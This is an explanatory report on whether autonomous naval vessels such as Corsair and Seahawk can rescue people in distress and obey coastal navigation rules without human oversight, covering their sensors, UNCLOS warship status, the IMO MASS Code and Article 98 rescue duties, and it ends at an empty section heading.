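# Can autonomous naval vessels help people in distress and obey coastal navigation rules without human oversight?

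## The vessels, the two duties and the degrees of human oversight

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship with nobody on board. A remote operator on another ship or ashore may steer it, or software on the vessel may choose its course and speed. The vessel is autonomous when that software can choose the vessel's actions, under stated conditions, without human intervention. Navies use uncrewed vessels to watch shipping, look for mines and track submarines, and some now use them to attack. These vessels share the water with fishing boats, ferries and yachts. Ships have long had two duties at sea. They must help people in danger, and near a foreign coast they must follow the coastal State's navigation rules. Whether a naval vessel can do both without human supervision depends partly on the law and partly on the vessel's sensors, software and hull.

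### Corsair and Seahawk

Two American vessels show the range of sizes. One is Corsair, a 24-foot (7.3-metre) motorboat made by the Texas company Saronic. Saronic's *Vessels* lists a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles, a top speed above 35 knots and a payload of 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms). Corsair probably cannot cover its full range at top speed. At 35 knots it would travel 1,000 nautical miles in under 29 hours, yet gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* describes company tests in which the boats loitered offshore for days while managing their own fuel. *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists Corsair's tasks as intelligence gathering, surface surveillance and logistics. It does not list rescue, although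 a Corsair picked up two helicopter aviators off Oman in June 2026, as MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reported.

Seahawk is much larger, at about 41 metres and 142 tonnes fully loaded, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025). It has twin diesel engines and a trimaran hull, a slim central body with a smaller float on each side. Its builder, the defence company Leidos, gave the fuel load as 14,000 gallons in a release carried in Seapower's *Leidos Completes Delivery of Seahawk MDUSV to U.S. Navy* (2021). That is roughly 45 tonnes, close to a third of the vessel's loaded weight. Leidos says the machinery can run for months without maintenance or a crew. Published figures for Sea Hunter, the slightly older vessel from which Leidos developed Seahawk, give a top speed of 27 knots and a range of about 10,000 nautical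 miles at 12 knots. Public descriptions of Seahawk's payload give the kinds of equipment but no weight. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* mentions surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines.

The Navy uses Seahawk to extend what its crewed ships can see and hear, and in autumn 2026 sent it to sea with an aircraft carrier's strike group. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that Seahawk could work far from the carrier as a remote sensor platform, though it is too slow to keep up when the carrier hurries. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, the Navy's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026) listed the general tasks of uncrewed vessels as scouting, screening, harassment and attrition,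 and said the Navy could put medium-sized ones at more risk than a crewed ship.

### What leaves with the crew

A crew needs space to stand watch, sleep, eat and wash. Designers of uncrewed vessels can omit that space and the equipment that supports people on board, which can make each vessel cheaper. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) lists this saving among the reasons to buy them. According to New Atlas, a technology magazine, the omitted features include living quarters, corridors, ladders, ventilators and work spaces.

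The most extreme example is Defiant, a 180-foot demonstrator commissioned by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. DARPA's *NOMARS* describes a ship with "no provision, allowance, or expectation for humans on board". This applies even during refuelling at sea, according to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022). Since nobody is on board to make repairs, the designers included enough spare machinery for the ship to make 15 knots after a year at sea, even as parts fail. In December 2025 Congress barred construction contracts for the first version of a planned class, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, until the Navy certified that the vessels would have no human support systems. The Navy has since cancelled that programme, as Gassler and Trinque told the Senate.

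An uncrewed vessel usually has neither a bridge nor a rescue boat, because it has no crew to use them. A rescue boat is a small boat that a ship lowers to pick people up, and it needs people to launch it, drive it and pull survivors over the side. On a crewed warship, the crew also rig a net or ladder, treat hypothermia and find survivors a bunk. A remote operator can supply some of the crew's judgement but can't do this physical work, and a vessel with no cabin has little shelter for anyone it manages to recover. Corsair's payload would cover the weight of five adults, but payload is a poor guide to whether an exhausted swimmer could get aboard.

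### The two duties

The duty to assist is a duty to help people found in danger at sea and to go to people known to be in distress. Its best-known statement is in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the treaty that sets out what States may and must do in each part of the ocean. UNCLOS tells States to require masters, the people legally responsible for ships, to help as far as they can without seriously endangering the ship, its crew or its passengers. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets detailed rules on how merchant ships are built, equipped and run, contains a similar duty. Most of SOLAS does not bind warships.

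The other duty is to follow coastal navigation rules. A State has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it, provided they keep moving and do not harm the coastal State's peace, good order or security. During passage, as on the high seas, they are subject to the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs), which cover which vessel gives way, what lights vessels show, how fast they may safely go and how they must keep a lookout. The coastal State can add its own arrangements, such as one-way traffic lanes, closed areas and points where ships report by radio.

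Each duty breaks down into the same five steps, though the work inside them differs.

| Step | Helping people in distress | Following coastal navigation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick up a head in the water, a raft, a flare or a distress call | Pick up other vessels, buoys, lane boundaries and radioed instructions |
| Assess | Tell a person from a buoy or a wave crest; judge how many there are and how urgent their need is | Work out which collision rule governs the encounter, whose waters these are and whether an instruction is genuine |
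| Decide | Divert, stay, or alert a better-placed ship, given the risks | Hold course, turn, slow down, or leave the area |
| Act | Approach without running anyone down, then recover people or keep them afloat and in sight | Manoeuvre early and plainly enough for others to read the intention |
| Report | Give a rescue centre the position, the number of people and their condition | Answer the coast station; report position, intentions and defects |

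Failure at any one of the five steps undermines the others. If, for illustration, a vessel got each step right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An excellent score for detection alone is therefore weak evidence that a vessel can fulfil the whole duty.

### What the sensors and radios provide

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, which gives the distance and bearing of whatever reflected them. It works in darkness and in most fog. Steel ships reflect strongly, but a person's head, a wooden skiff or a rubber boat reflects weakly, and its echo can vanish among the echoes from waves.

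An ordinary camera shows details that radar cannot, such as colour, shape, a flag, a waving arm and the pattern of lights that indicates a vessel's heading at night. It needs light and clear air, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Thermal cameras form a picture from heat, so a warm head can stand out against cold water at night. Water blocks the infrared they use, so they show only the part of a person above the surface, and heavy rain, fog or spray weakens the image. Corsair carries both kinds. At a trade show, the defence publisher Janes (2025) watched Saronic's staff switch between the daylight and infrared pictures during a simulated mission.

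The distance to the sea horizon in nautical miles is about 2.08 times the square root of the observer's height in metres. A camera 3 metres above the water, a plausible height on a small boat, has a horizon of about 3.6 nautical miles, compared with about 9.3 for a lookout 20 metres up on a large warship. Waves hide a swimmer at much shorter distances than these, but the lower camera still has the worse view.

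The automatic identification system (AIS) depends on other vessels transmitting. Ships that carry it broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds, and any receiver in range can plot them. SOLAS requires AIS on most larger merchant ships, but many small craft have none, warships may switch it off, and a transmitter can send false data. Marine radio carries voice, including calls from coast stations, and coded digital alerts. It is part of the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), the worldwide system of radio alerts, beacons and safety messages. A distress call may give the position of people far beyond any camera's view, but only if someone was able to send it. The vessel has to rely on radar and cameras to find a swimmer with no beacon.

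### Four arrangements of people and software

Human oversight here means that a person can understand what the vessel is doing, check its decisions and override them in time. The arrangement determines who carries out the five steps and who checks them.

With a crew on board, people do the work with the help of instruments and can also carry out physical tasks themselves. Under remote steering, an operator elsewhere makes the decisions and the vessel carries out the commands. The operator knows only what the vessel's sensors detect and the link transmits. Under autonomy with a supervisor, software runs the vessel while a person watches and can step in. Under autonomy with no supervisor, software handles all five steps and nobody can correct it in time.

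Military writers divide supervised operation into two kinds. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" lets the software act and intervenes if something looks wrong. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, an opinion column, describes a demonstration in which one operator directed three uncrewed boats, either in or on the loop. According to the column, the navy wants fewer operators because each one who embarks on a ship needs a bunk and food. But a person watching three vessels oversees each less closely than a person watching one, and an operator who is able to intervene may still do so too late.

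These arrangements describe how a vessel is working at a given moment, so the same vessel can switch between several of them. In *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, the Navy photographer Plummer (2026) recorded a sailor operating Seahawk through a local remote-control system in April. In a September company release published by Seapower, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), Leidos credits the same vessel with autonomous navigation, compliance with the collision rules and automatic avoidance of restricted areas, along with remote control over backup links. A statement that Seahawk did something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what was in control at the time.

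Operating without human oversight is the last arrangement, autonomy with no supervisor. Navies do not necessarily plan to use it routinely. Gassler and Trinque told senators that crewed ships would assure command and control of uncrewed ones even in the hardest combat conditions. But communication links fail and enemies jam them, and a vessel that loses its link is unsupervised until the link returns. Saronic's offshore tests included operations with communications cut off, according to gCaptain. Designers can provide a fallback state, a predefined safe condition that the vessel enters when it can no longer operate within its limits, such as stopping or heading for a set point. Stopping may keep the vessel safe without helping a person who is drowning half a mile away.

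Evidence gathered under one degree of human oversight does not automatically apply to another. When a supervised vessel avoids a fishing boat, either the software or the supervisor may have spotted it. A smooth passage under remote steering tests the hull, the link and the operator, but not the software's judgement. Some findings do apply under any arrangement. A thermal camera forms the same image whoever interprets it, and a hull that rolls too violently to take a survivor aboard will do so however the vessel is supervised. Evidence of failure also often carries over better than evidence of success. If the sensors missed a raft while a supervisor was watching the screens, they would still miss it without the supervisor.

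### The kinds of evidence

Legal texts can establish what a naval vessel must do and whether the law requires a person to be in charge, but they cannot show that a machine is able to do it. Trials with people, dummies and small craft in the water have measured the chance of detection at given distances and in given weather, and their results hold only for similar conditions. Radio tests show whether a distress call or an official instruction arrives, but separate evidence is needed to show that software interprets it correctly.

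Simulations can test collision-avoidance software in thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the other ships behave only as programmed. Sea trials involve real waves and traffic but far fewer encounters, often with staff ready to take over. Experiments with remote supervisors measure how quickly and how well people notice trouble and intervene, and so whether nominal supervision provides real oversight. The operating record shows what vessels have done outside tests, but it is the most selective evidence, since navies and manufacturers choose much of what they publish, and reports often omit whether a person or the software made the key decision.

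## Legal texts on who must be in charge of an uncrewed warship

The law of armed conflict does not specifically prohibit autonomous functions on warships. Liivoja and Massingham argue in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* that an older rule may still limit them, because it requires a military unit to be "under the command" of someone. For ships, this rule is part of the definition of a warship in Article 29 of UNCLOS. In an international armed conflict, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, above all the right to use force against the enemy. A navy that wants to send an armed uncrewed vessel to war therefore has a strong interest in having it classed as a warship. Warship status matters less in peacetime than it might seem.

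### The definition of a warship

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a State's armed forces and carries external marks showing its nationality. It must be commanded by an officer whom the government has commissioned and whose name appears in the service list, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". States first agreed these conditions in 1907, in the seventh Hague Convention. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (Schmitt and Goddard, 2017) describes them as customary law. Customary law also binds States that have not joined UNCLOS, such as the United States, which accepts many of the treaty's provisions as custom.

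| Element of Article 29 | Remote steering by naval personnel | Autonomy with no supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A ship | Disputed, because UNCLOS does not define a ship | Equally disputed |
| Belongs to the armed forces | Met if the navy owns the vessel | Met if the navy owns the vessel |
| External marks | Met by a naval flag or painted marks | Met by a naval flag or painted marks |
| Commissioned officer in command | Met if an officer can command from elsewhere | Doubtful: an officer ordered the mission but cannot direct it |
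| Crew under military discipline | Met if remote operators count as the crew | Hard to meet, since nobody is operating the vessel |

The dispute over the word "ship" comes from other parts of UNCLOS. Article 94 requires States to make sure that each ship has a master, officers and a suitable crew, and Schmitt and Goddard infer that the treaty's drafters had manned ships in mind. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, also takes Article 94 to require a crew. Other treaties have broader definitions. The collision rules cover every kind of water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Schmitt and Goddard thought this might leave out uncrewed craft that carry neither goods nor people. But Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, finds it hard to imagine a ship that transports nothing,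 since even research drones carry payloads (*Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*). Imura's argument is stronger, because a boat with room for a payload, such as Corsair, is at least capable of transport.

Schmitt and Goddard accept that a navy could own an uncrewed vessel and mark it properly. But they argue that the law would have to stretch its idea of command to include remote control, and that a vessel with nobody on board plainly fails the requirement of a crew. Their accepted manuscript concludes that such vessels "cannot be warships" as the law stands, while the abstract of the published version, *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, calls warship status only "unlikely". Yoshida, in an Osaka University journal, calls the status "highly controversial", also because of the human element in the definition.

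### Reading the article by its purpose

The rival interpretation starts from the problem the definition was meant to solve. From the 16th century to the mid-19th, governments licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy vessels for profit. Governments often had little control over them, and some privateers abused their licences. European powers abolished privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, but navies kept converting merchant ships for war. The 1907 convention set conditions for those conversions, and the United Nations' legal experts based their definition of a warship on that convention when they drafted articles on the law of the sea in 1956, according to Marine Technology News.

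According to this history, the requirement of a disciplined crew was meant to keep armed ships under State control. The drafters assumed people would be on board, so they had no reason to insist on it. Imura concludes that the people who operate a warship must be under military discipline but need not be physically present. The same reasoning applies to command. Imura cites research on American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine that found a commander need not make every decision or guide every action.

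This is the more convincing account of remote steering, because a sailor at a control station is as subject to orders and punishment as one on a bridge. It also has a less welcome consequence for navies. A vessel could fail the test if it were steered remotely by a manufacturer's civilian technician, who would not be under military discipline.

The purposive reading gives much weaker support for treating a vessel with no supervisor as a warship. Imura accepts warship status when a person is in the loop or on the loop, but not when people are out of the loop. He argues that the command requirement is meaningful only if the commander is aware of the operations carried out under that command. Command responsibility also depends on what the officer could reasonably foresee, and Imura thinks a commander may be unable to foresee what an armed autonomous system will do. An officer may therefore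 be unable to answer for software in the way officers already answer for subordinates who act out of their sight. Imura also finds it unclear whether responsibility would lie with the officer who launched the vessel, the one who allocated it to the mission or the one who brought the design into service. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy officers writing in a personal capacity, asked the same question, "Who Is the Captain Now?", about remotely operated ships.

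If Imura's dividing line means that a vessel is a warship only while someone can supervise it, the vessel could lose and regain that status with its radio link. A sensible interpretation would consider whether a named officer and a disciplined crew are responsible for the vessel and can normally control it. A vessel that lost its link for ten minutes would then remain a warship, but one that a navy sent out for a month with no means of intervention would have a much weaker claim.

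### Immunity without the label

Sovereign immunity means other States may not board, seize or arrest a vessel. UNCLOS recognises it for warships and, in almost the same terms, for other government ships on non-commercial service. Suitably marked and authorised government ships also have several of a warship's peacetime powers, such as seizing pirate vessels and pursuing offenders from coastal waters. Schmitt and Goddard therefore consider warship status less important in peacetime than it first appears. If Seahawk is a ship and the Navy uses it only for government business, it has immunity whether or not it is a warship.

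An uncrewed craft that does not count as a ship has a weaker claim to immunity. According to Schmitt and Goddard, the German Navy's legal manual gives such craft immunity when an immune ship controls them. The United States went further in its 2007 handbook for naval commanders and treated uncrewed craft on exclusively government, non-commercial service as immune in their own right, whatever launched them. Schmitt and Goddard support this position because international law protects State property in general, although they call that principle poorly understood.

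State practice on the immunity of uncrewed craft is thin and somewhat inconsistent. In December 2016 Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that an American government ship was operating about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its return, and China gave it back about five days later. The United States made a similar claim against Iran. But China does not seem to have protested when Indonesia took a Chinese glider, according to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* The article describes the immunity of craft that are not ships as not entirely settled.

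The Pentagon's statement went further than the 2007 handbook by using the word "vessel". The handbook had classed uncrewed systems as "other naval craft". Schmitt and Goddard expected the next edition to adopt the new word and to confirm that uncrewed craft have the navigational rights of ships. The Navy has since reissued the handbook, and the latest edition that Imura cites is from March 2022, so the 2007 wording is best taken as the starting point of the American position. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, a Global ECCO article published by the US Naval Postgraduate School to support the Navy's planning, says that a system's legal treatment still depends on whether it is a ship or vessel, and that very few laws deal specifically with uncrewed systems.

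Naval lawyers have also considered treating uncrewed vessels as weapons. Slides by Commander Tuckett, headed "Naval Legal Services", consider whether such a craft is a vessel or a weapon. If it is a vessel, the slides discuss belligerent rights and immunity. If it is a weapon, a State bound by the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review its legality beforehand, and its use calls for "context appropriate human involvement". A navy that classified the craft as a weapon would therefore still have to provide some human control.

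RSIS recommends that States classify maritime drones case by case because they differ widely in size and use. That is reasonable for Corsair and Seahawk, but rivals could classify the same vessel differently. Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion piece on the South China Sea, describes a hypothetical dispute in which one side insists that its uncrewed craft are lawful warships and the other treats their use as a violation. Immunity would not resolve that dispute in wartime, because it does not protect one belligerent's vessels from another. It limits what a coastal State may do to an offending vessel, but it does not excuse the offence or determine who must be in charge.

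### Masters, officers and crew

Article 94(4) comes closer to requiring a particular person. A State must ensure that every ship flying its flag is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, including in seamanship and navigation. The crew's qualifications and numbers must suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. The master, the officers and, as far as appropriate, the crew must know the international rules on safety of life, collisions, pollution and radio, and the State must require them to obey those rules.

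The text lets the size of the crew depend on the ship, so a State can argue that a vessel designed to run without people needs a crew of zero. Imura quotes legal scholars who argue that a crew of zero can be adequate under SOLAS if the operation is safe. But the text requires every ship to have a master in charge, who must be qualified and capable of obeying the law. Software can follow a collision rule, but a State cannot require it to do so under threat of court action or a lost licence, as it can with a person.

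"In the charge of" does not necessarily require the officer to be on board. The words fit a remote master who receives enough information and can give effective orders reasonably well, but they fit an officer who launches the vessel and then has no contact with it badly. On the strict view that Article 94 presupposes people on board, even the remote master does not meet the requirement. But a State that goes on to conclude from this view that an uncrewed vessel is not a ship also puts the vessel's right of innocent passage in doubt, which few navies would want.

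Under Rule 2 of the collision rules, nothing in the rules exonerates a vessel, or its "owner, master or crew", from the consequences of failing to comply or of neglecting a precaution that good seamanship demands. The wording presupposes people to blame, but it does not require all of them to exist or to be on board. If an uncrewed naval vessel had neither master nor crew, its owner, the State, would still be responsible.

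Rule 2 also refers to the "ordinary practice of seamen" and allows a departure from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. This can be read as a standard of performance that software would have to meet however it reached its decisions. That reading is at least as natural as one that requires a human mariner, so Rule 2 only weakly supports a legal ban on unsupervised vessels. It is stronger evidence that a navy remains responsible for a vessel it leaves unsupervised.

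### The MASS Code

Neither UNCLOS nor the collision rules specify what a remote master must be able to do. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addressed that question for merchant ships in the MASS Code, which is printed in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Governments may apply this voluntary code to autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships from 1 July 2026. Most of its provisions use "should".

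Chapter 2 excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. The Code also applies only to ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, which generally starts at 500 gross tonnage for cargo ships. The resolution only invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, and even a civilian version of Corsair would be one of these smaller vessels.

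For ships within its scope, the Code permits autonomy only if a person remains responsible. Under section 8.7, remote operators and any crew should be able to exercise human oversight, in much the sense already described. The section also states that operation "without any human interaction has limitations", so the people responsible should always be able and prepared to take over, with ample time and enough information to do so. A human master should be responsible in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary. Experiments are needed to establish whether people can take over in time, and the Code assumes that an approval process can answer this question.

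Section 14.2 allows the master to work from a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any time, and each handover should give the incoming master time to understand the situation. The Code does not expressly prohibit one master from being responsible for several ships, and it provides for centres that operate more than one. Under the Code, adding a second ship may require a review of the assumptions on which the authorities approved the first.

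The master should be on board whenever anyone else is. Taken literally, this would apply as soon as an uncrewed ship picked up a survivor, although chapter 21, on search and rescue, is plainly written on the assumption that rescued people will communicate with a remote centre. The drafters presumably had maintenance staff and passengers in mind, but the two provisions are not fully consistent.

The navigation chapter divides decisions between the master and the software. Under section 16.4.1, the system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to it, until the master has checked and approved it. The software may then follow the route within set limits and, under a separate provision, take action to avoid a collision. It should alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the plan. So an autonomous cargo ship could turn to avoid a ferry without the master's prior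 approval. A long diversion towards a reported life raft looks much more like a change to the voyage plan and, if so, would need that approval.

Section 16.5 adds an override for the navigation system. The override should be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give immediate control from any place where someone can exercise it. Independence matters because an override that runs through faulty software may fail with it.

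An override from shore needs a working link, and the Code covers loss of that link separately. Operators should monitor the link and have measures ready in case it fails, including having the ship enter a fallback state when necessary. That state should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment while the ship recovers. The Code thus allows for periods when nobody can reach the ship, but as a condition to manage and end rather than a normal way to run a voyage.

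IMO plans to make the Code mandatory through a new chapter of SOLAS that would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, it intends to gather reports from ships using the voluntary version and have its specialist committees review the text. It also plans to assess whether the mandatory version is mature enough, and may revise the date.

### What follows for navies

One view is that the voluntary code for cargo ships has no bearing on warships. States expressly excluded warships from it, so it would be odd to apply it to them by implication. There are also good reasons for the exclusion. A merchant ship that loses contact can stop and call for help, but a warship that did so under jamming could let the enemy capture it. Navies also already have a chain of command to assign responsibility. On this view, Article 29 remains the legal test for an uncrewed warship, alongside Article 94(4)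 and the collision rules, and each navy may decide how much supervision those texts require.

The Code will also influence how people interpret the texts that do bind navies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can count towards a treaty's meaning if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. Before the Code was complete, Imura relied on IMO's work on autonomous ships to argue that a vessel with nobody on board can be a ship under UNCLOS. The adopted text strengthens that argument because it describes a ship whose master is ashore. Article 94(5) of UNCLOS also requires States to conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices when they carry out their duties concerning masters and crews. If the Code's oversight provisions become normal in merchant shipping, a State will find it harder to claim that a vessel nobody can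 supervise is in someone's charge. An investigator could also use those provisions for comparison when assessing good seamanship after a collision.

The first answer is correct about what navies are obliged to do today. A navy does not breach the MASS Code by sending out an unsupervised vessel, and a voluntary text that came into effect only three months ago is weak evidence of general practice. But navies cannot easily rely on only the part of the Code that suits them. The provision that best supports a warship with nobody on board lets a master command from ashore, on the condition that a human remains responsible and has the means to intervene.

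## Legal texts on helping people in distress

The duty to assist also depends on someone being in charge, because Article 98(1) of UNCLOS requires each State to impose it on "the master of a ship flying its flag". If an uncrewed vessel's master works ashore, the State can order that person to assist and provide the means to do so. If nobody can communicate with the vessel, the State has to program the response into its software before departure, and the treaty does not settle whether that would satisfy the duty.

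### The three parts of Article 98(1)

Under part (a), the master must assist any person "found at sea in danger of being lost". Under part (b), a master who learns that people are in distress must go to their rescue "with all possible speed". Under part (c), after a collision, the master must help the other ship, its crew and its passengers and, where possible, give it the name of the master's own ship, its port of registry and the nearest port where it will call.

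In *(No) Help in Sight?*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Halog reads (a) as a broad duty to contribute to a rescue, and (b) as a more demanding duty to bring people aboard, give them food, water and medical treatment, and take them to a place of safety. On this reading, a master would owe more to people over the horizon than to people alongside, which is odd. A simpler reading is that (b) adds a duty to travel to the people in distress, and that the help owed to them is the same in both cases.

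Under all three parts of the article, the master need not act where this would seriously endanger "the ship, the crew or the passengers". Part (b) alone also limits the duty to action that "may reasonably be expected" of the master. Halog gives the example of a ship several days away from people in distress when other vessels are much closer. Nobody could reasonably expect such a detour, though this might change if no other ship were available.

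Both limits work differently when nobody is on board. With no crew or passengers to endanger, only danger to the ship itself can excuse inaction. Heavy seas might justify a frigate captain's decision not to send sailors out in a small boat, but they are a weaker excuse for keeping an uncrewed vessel away.

The duties in (a) and (b) also depend on knowledge, since someone must find the people or be told about them. An uncrewed vessel's camera could record a swimmer without the software recognising one, and its radio could receive a distress call that no person hears. If the duty began only when a human master knew, a navy could reduce its obligations by fitting poor sensors or leaving the radio unmonitored. That result would be inconsistent with a good-faith reading of the treaty. Part (c) raises a similar problem, because a vessel as heavy as Seahawk might run over a wooden skiff with little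 more than a jolt. The software would have to recognise the collision before the vessel could stop and help.

### Why the duty reaches warships

Chapter V of SOLAS contains more detailed rules on answering distress calls. It exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, and only encourages them to act consistently with it as far as is reasonable and practicable. The 1989 *International Convention on Salvage* mainly governs payment for saving ships and cargo, but its Article 10 also places a duty to save life on "every master". Article 4 excludes warships and other State vessels with sovereign immunity unless their own State decides otherwise.

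Article 98 has no exemption for warships. The drafters of UNCLOS could have written one, as they did in Article 236, which exempts warships from the treaty's provisions on protecting the marine environment. Sovereign immunity also does not release the flag State from its own obligation under the treaty. Slides by the international lawyer Heidar list Article 98(1) among the obligations of flag States.

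As customary law, the duty also binds States that are not party to UNCLOS, including the United States. According to *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022), States, international bodies and leading scholars all describe it as custom. Halog traces the written rule to the 1910 salvage convention, which required masters to help everybody in danger of being lost, "even though an enemy". An Italian court in Agrigento later considered the duty in Article 98 of UNCLOS so fundamental that two States could not set it aside by agreement.

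*The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* notes that the treaties give no clear rule on where rescued people should disembark. Ships with survivors on board may therefore wait at sea while governments argue about a port. A few hours on an open deck might be tolerable in warm, calm weather, but several days would not be.

Navies therefore have a basic duty to help people in distress, but most of the detailed rules that accompany this duty for merchant ships do not apply to them. Neither SOLAS nor the Salvage Convention requires warships to carry particular rescue equipment.

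### The Italian navy ship Libra

A crewed warship can also fail people in distress. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021), in A.S. and others v. Italy, concern a fishing vessel that sank in the Mediterranean on 11 October 2013. It reportedly carried more than 400 people, most of them Syrian refugees, and an estimated 200 or more died. The Italian navy ship Libra was about an hour away.

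The passengers telephoned the rescue centre in Rome at about 11 a.m. according to the complainants and at 12.26 p.m. according to Italy. Their vessel was in Malta's search and rescue area, and Malta confirmed in writing at 2.35 p.m. that it would coordinate the operation. Italian officers spent much of the afternoon discussing whether to send the navy ship Libra, while Malta asked for it more than once. The passengers' vessel had capsized by 5.07 p.m., and Libra arrived at about 6 p.m. The complainants cited recorded telephone calls in which the navy ordered Libra to move away, in case Maltese patrol boats saw it and left the rescue to Italy.

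The Committee held Malta principally responsible for the operation, although the headline of UN News' *Italy failed to rescue over 200 migrants in 2013 Mediterranean disaster* (2021) names only Italy. The Committee still found that Italy had violated the right to life. Italy had not explained its slow response to the first calls or its delay in sending Libra, and it had not clearly refuted the claim about the order to sail away. The Committee also faulted Italy for not investigating the deaths promptly.

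The decision is a limited precedent. The Committee applied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, and did not rule on whether Italy had breached Article 98. Its Views carry authority but are not court judgments. Five members dissented, mainly because they thought the people on the boat were not under Italy's jurisdiction. One of them, Andreas Zimmermann, nevertheless wrote that Italy had clearly violated the law of the sea by refusing to let Libra attempt a rescue.

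The majority based jurisdiction on a "special relationship of dependency" between Italy and the people on the boat. The relationship arose from their calls to Rome, the rescue centre's continuing involvement and Libra's position nearby, together with Italy's duties under the law of the sea. None of those facts depends on Libra having a crew. A navy whose control centre took a distress call while one of its uncrewed vessels was an hour away could be in much the same position.

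Libra's crew could have reached the boat before it capsized. The failure lay in the decision, which officers ashore controlled. A crew therefore does not protect people in distress from a bad order, although an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board who might see the boat and object. Zimmermann also feared that the ruling might lead States to keep their ships away from boats in distress. A navy could program an uncrewed vessel to avoid such boats, and no officer would then need to give the order during an incident.

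### The argument that an empty vessel owes less

Some legal writers think the standard should be lower for ships with nobody on board. Halog summarises their reasoning briefly. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 98 requires only what a master can do without serious danger and what others can reasonably expect.
2. What others can reasonably expect depends on the ship as it is when the emergency happens, including its equipment and the people on board.
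3. A vessel with no crew, rescue boat or shelter cannot recover people or look after them.
4. Article 98 does not tell States how to build or equip their ships.
5. The master of such a vessel therefore owes only the help that the vessel can give, such as passing on the alert.

The first premise is too broad, because the words about reasonable expectation limit only the duty to travel to people in distress, not the duty to help people whom the ship finds. The argument can still cover people the ship finds, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, but it then relies on the ship's inability to help rather than on a limit in the text.

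Halog denies that the third premise is true of all uncrewed ships. Designers could fit devices that let people climb aboard and an emergency space with food, water and basic medical supplies. The vessel could then carry the survivors to shore, though Halog accepts that no medically trained staff could treat them. The premise is therefore true only of vessels designed without these features.

The main disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Halog describes the duty to assist as one of due diligence, meaning that a State must take all necessary and appropriate measures to meet it. Even a willing crew could not rescue anyone without equipment, supplies or training. A State that made no preparations would therefore defeat the purpose of the rule, contrary to the requirement to interpret treaties in good faith. On this view, a State that must require rescue must also build in some capacity for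 it.

Halog supports this by citing a 2022 thesis in which Mandrioli argues that economic considerations alone cannot justify lower levels of assistance. Otherwise, Mandrioli writes, the technology "maximizes profits minimizing human lives' protection". Navies can partly answer this objection, because they also use crewless vessels to keep sailors out of danger. But protecting sailors does not justify leaving out a life raft or a boarding ladder, since carrying them puts no sailor at risk.

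Halog's argument should be limited by what a vessel can do. A harbour tug or a small patrol boat cannot shelter thirty people, and its flag State does not breach Article 98 by building it. Under IMO's guidelines on treating rescued people, which Halog cites, the master should do everything possible "within the capabilities and limitations of the ship". The duty to prepare must likewise vary with a vessel's size, range and likely distance from other help. A good radio and some flotation equipment might be enough for a small boat like Corsair, but a vessel that can cross an ocean alone should carry more.

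The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about the master's conduct and one about the State's. It would be unfair to blame a remote master during an emergency for failing to lower a ladder that the vessel does not have, but it is fair to ask the State why it sent the vessel out without one. Article 98 places its obligation on the State, so a master's good excuse does not necessarily excuse the government that designed, bought and deployed the vessel.

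Congress's condition for the now-cancelled Modular Attack Surface Craft could have discouraged designers from including even a heated shelter for survivors. The same problem will arise whenever a customer treats the absence of living space as proof that a ship is uncrewed.

### Chapter 21 of the MASS Code

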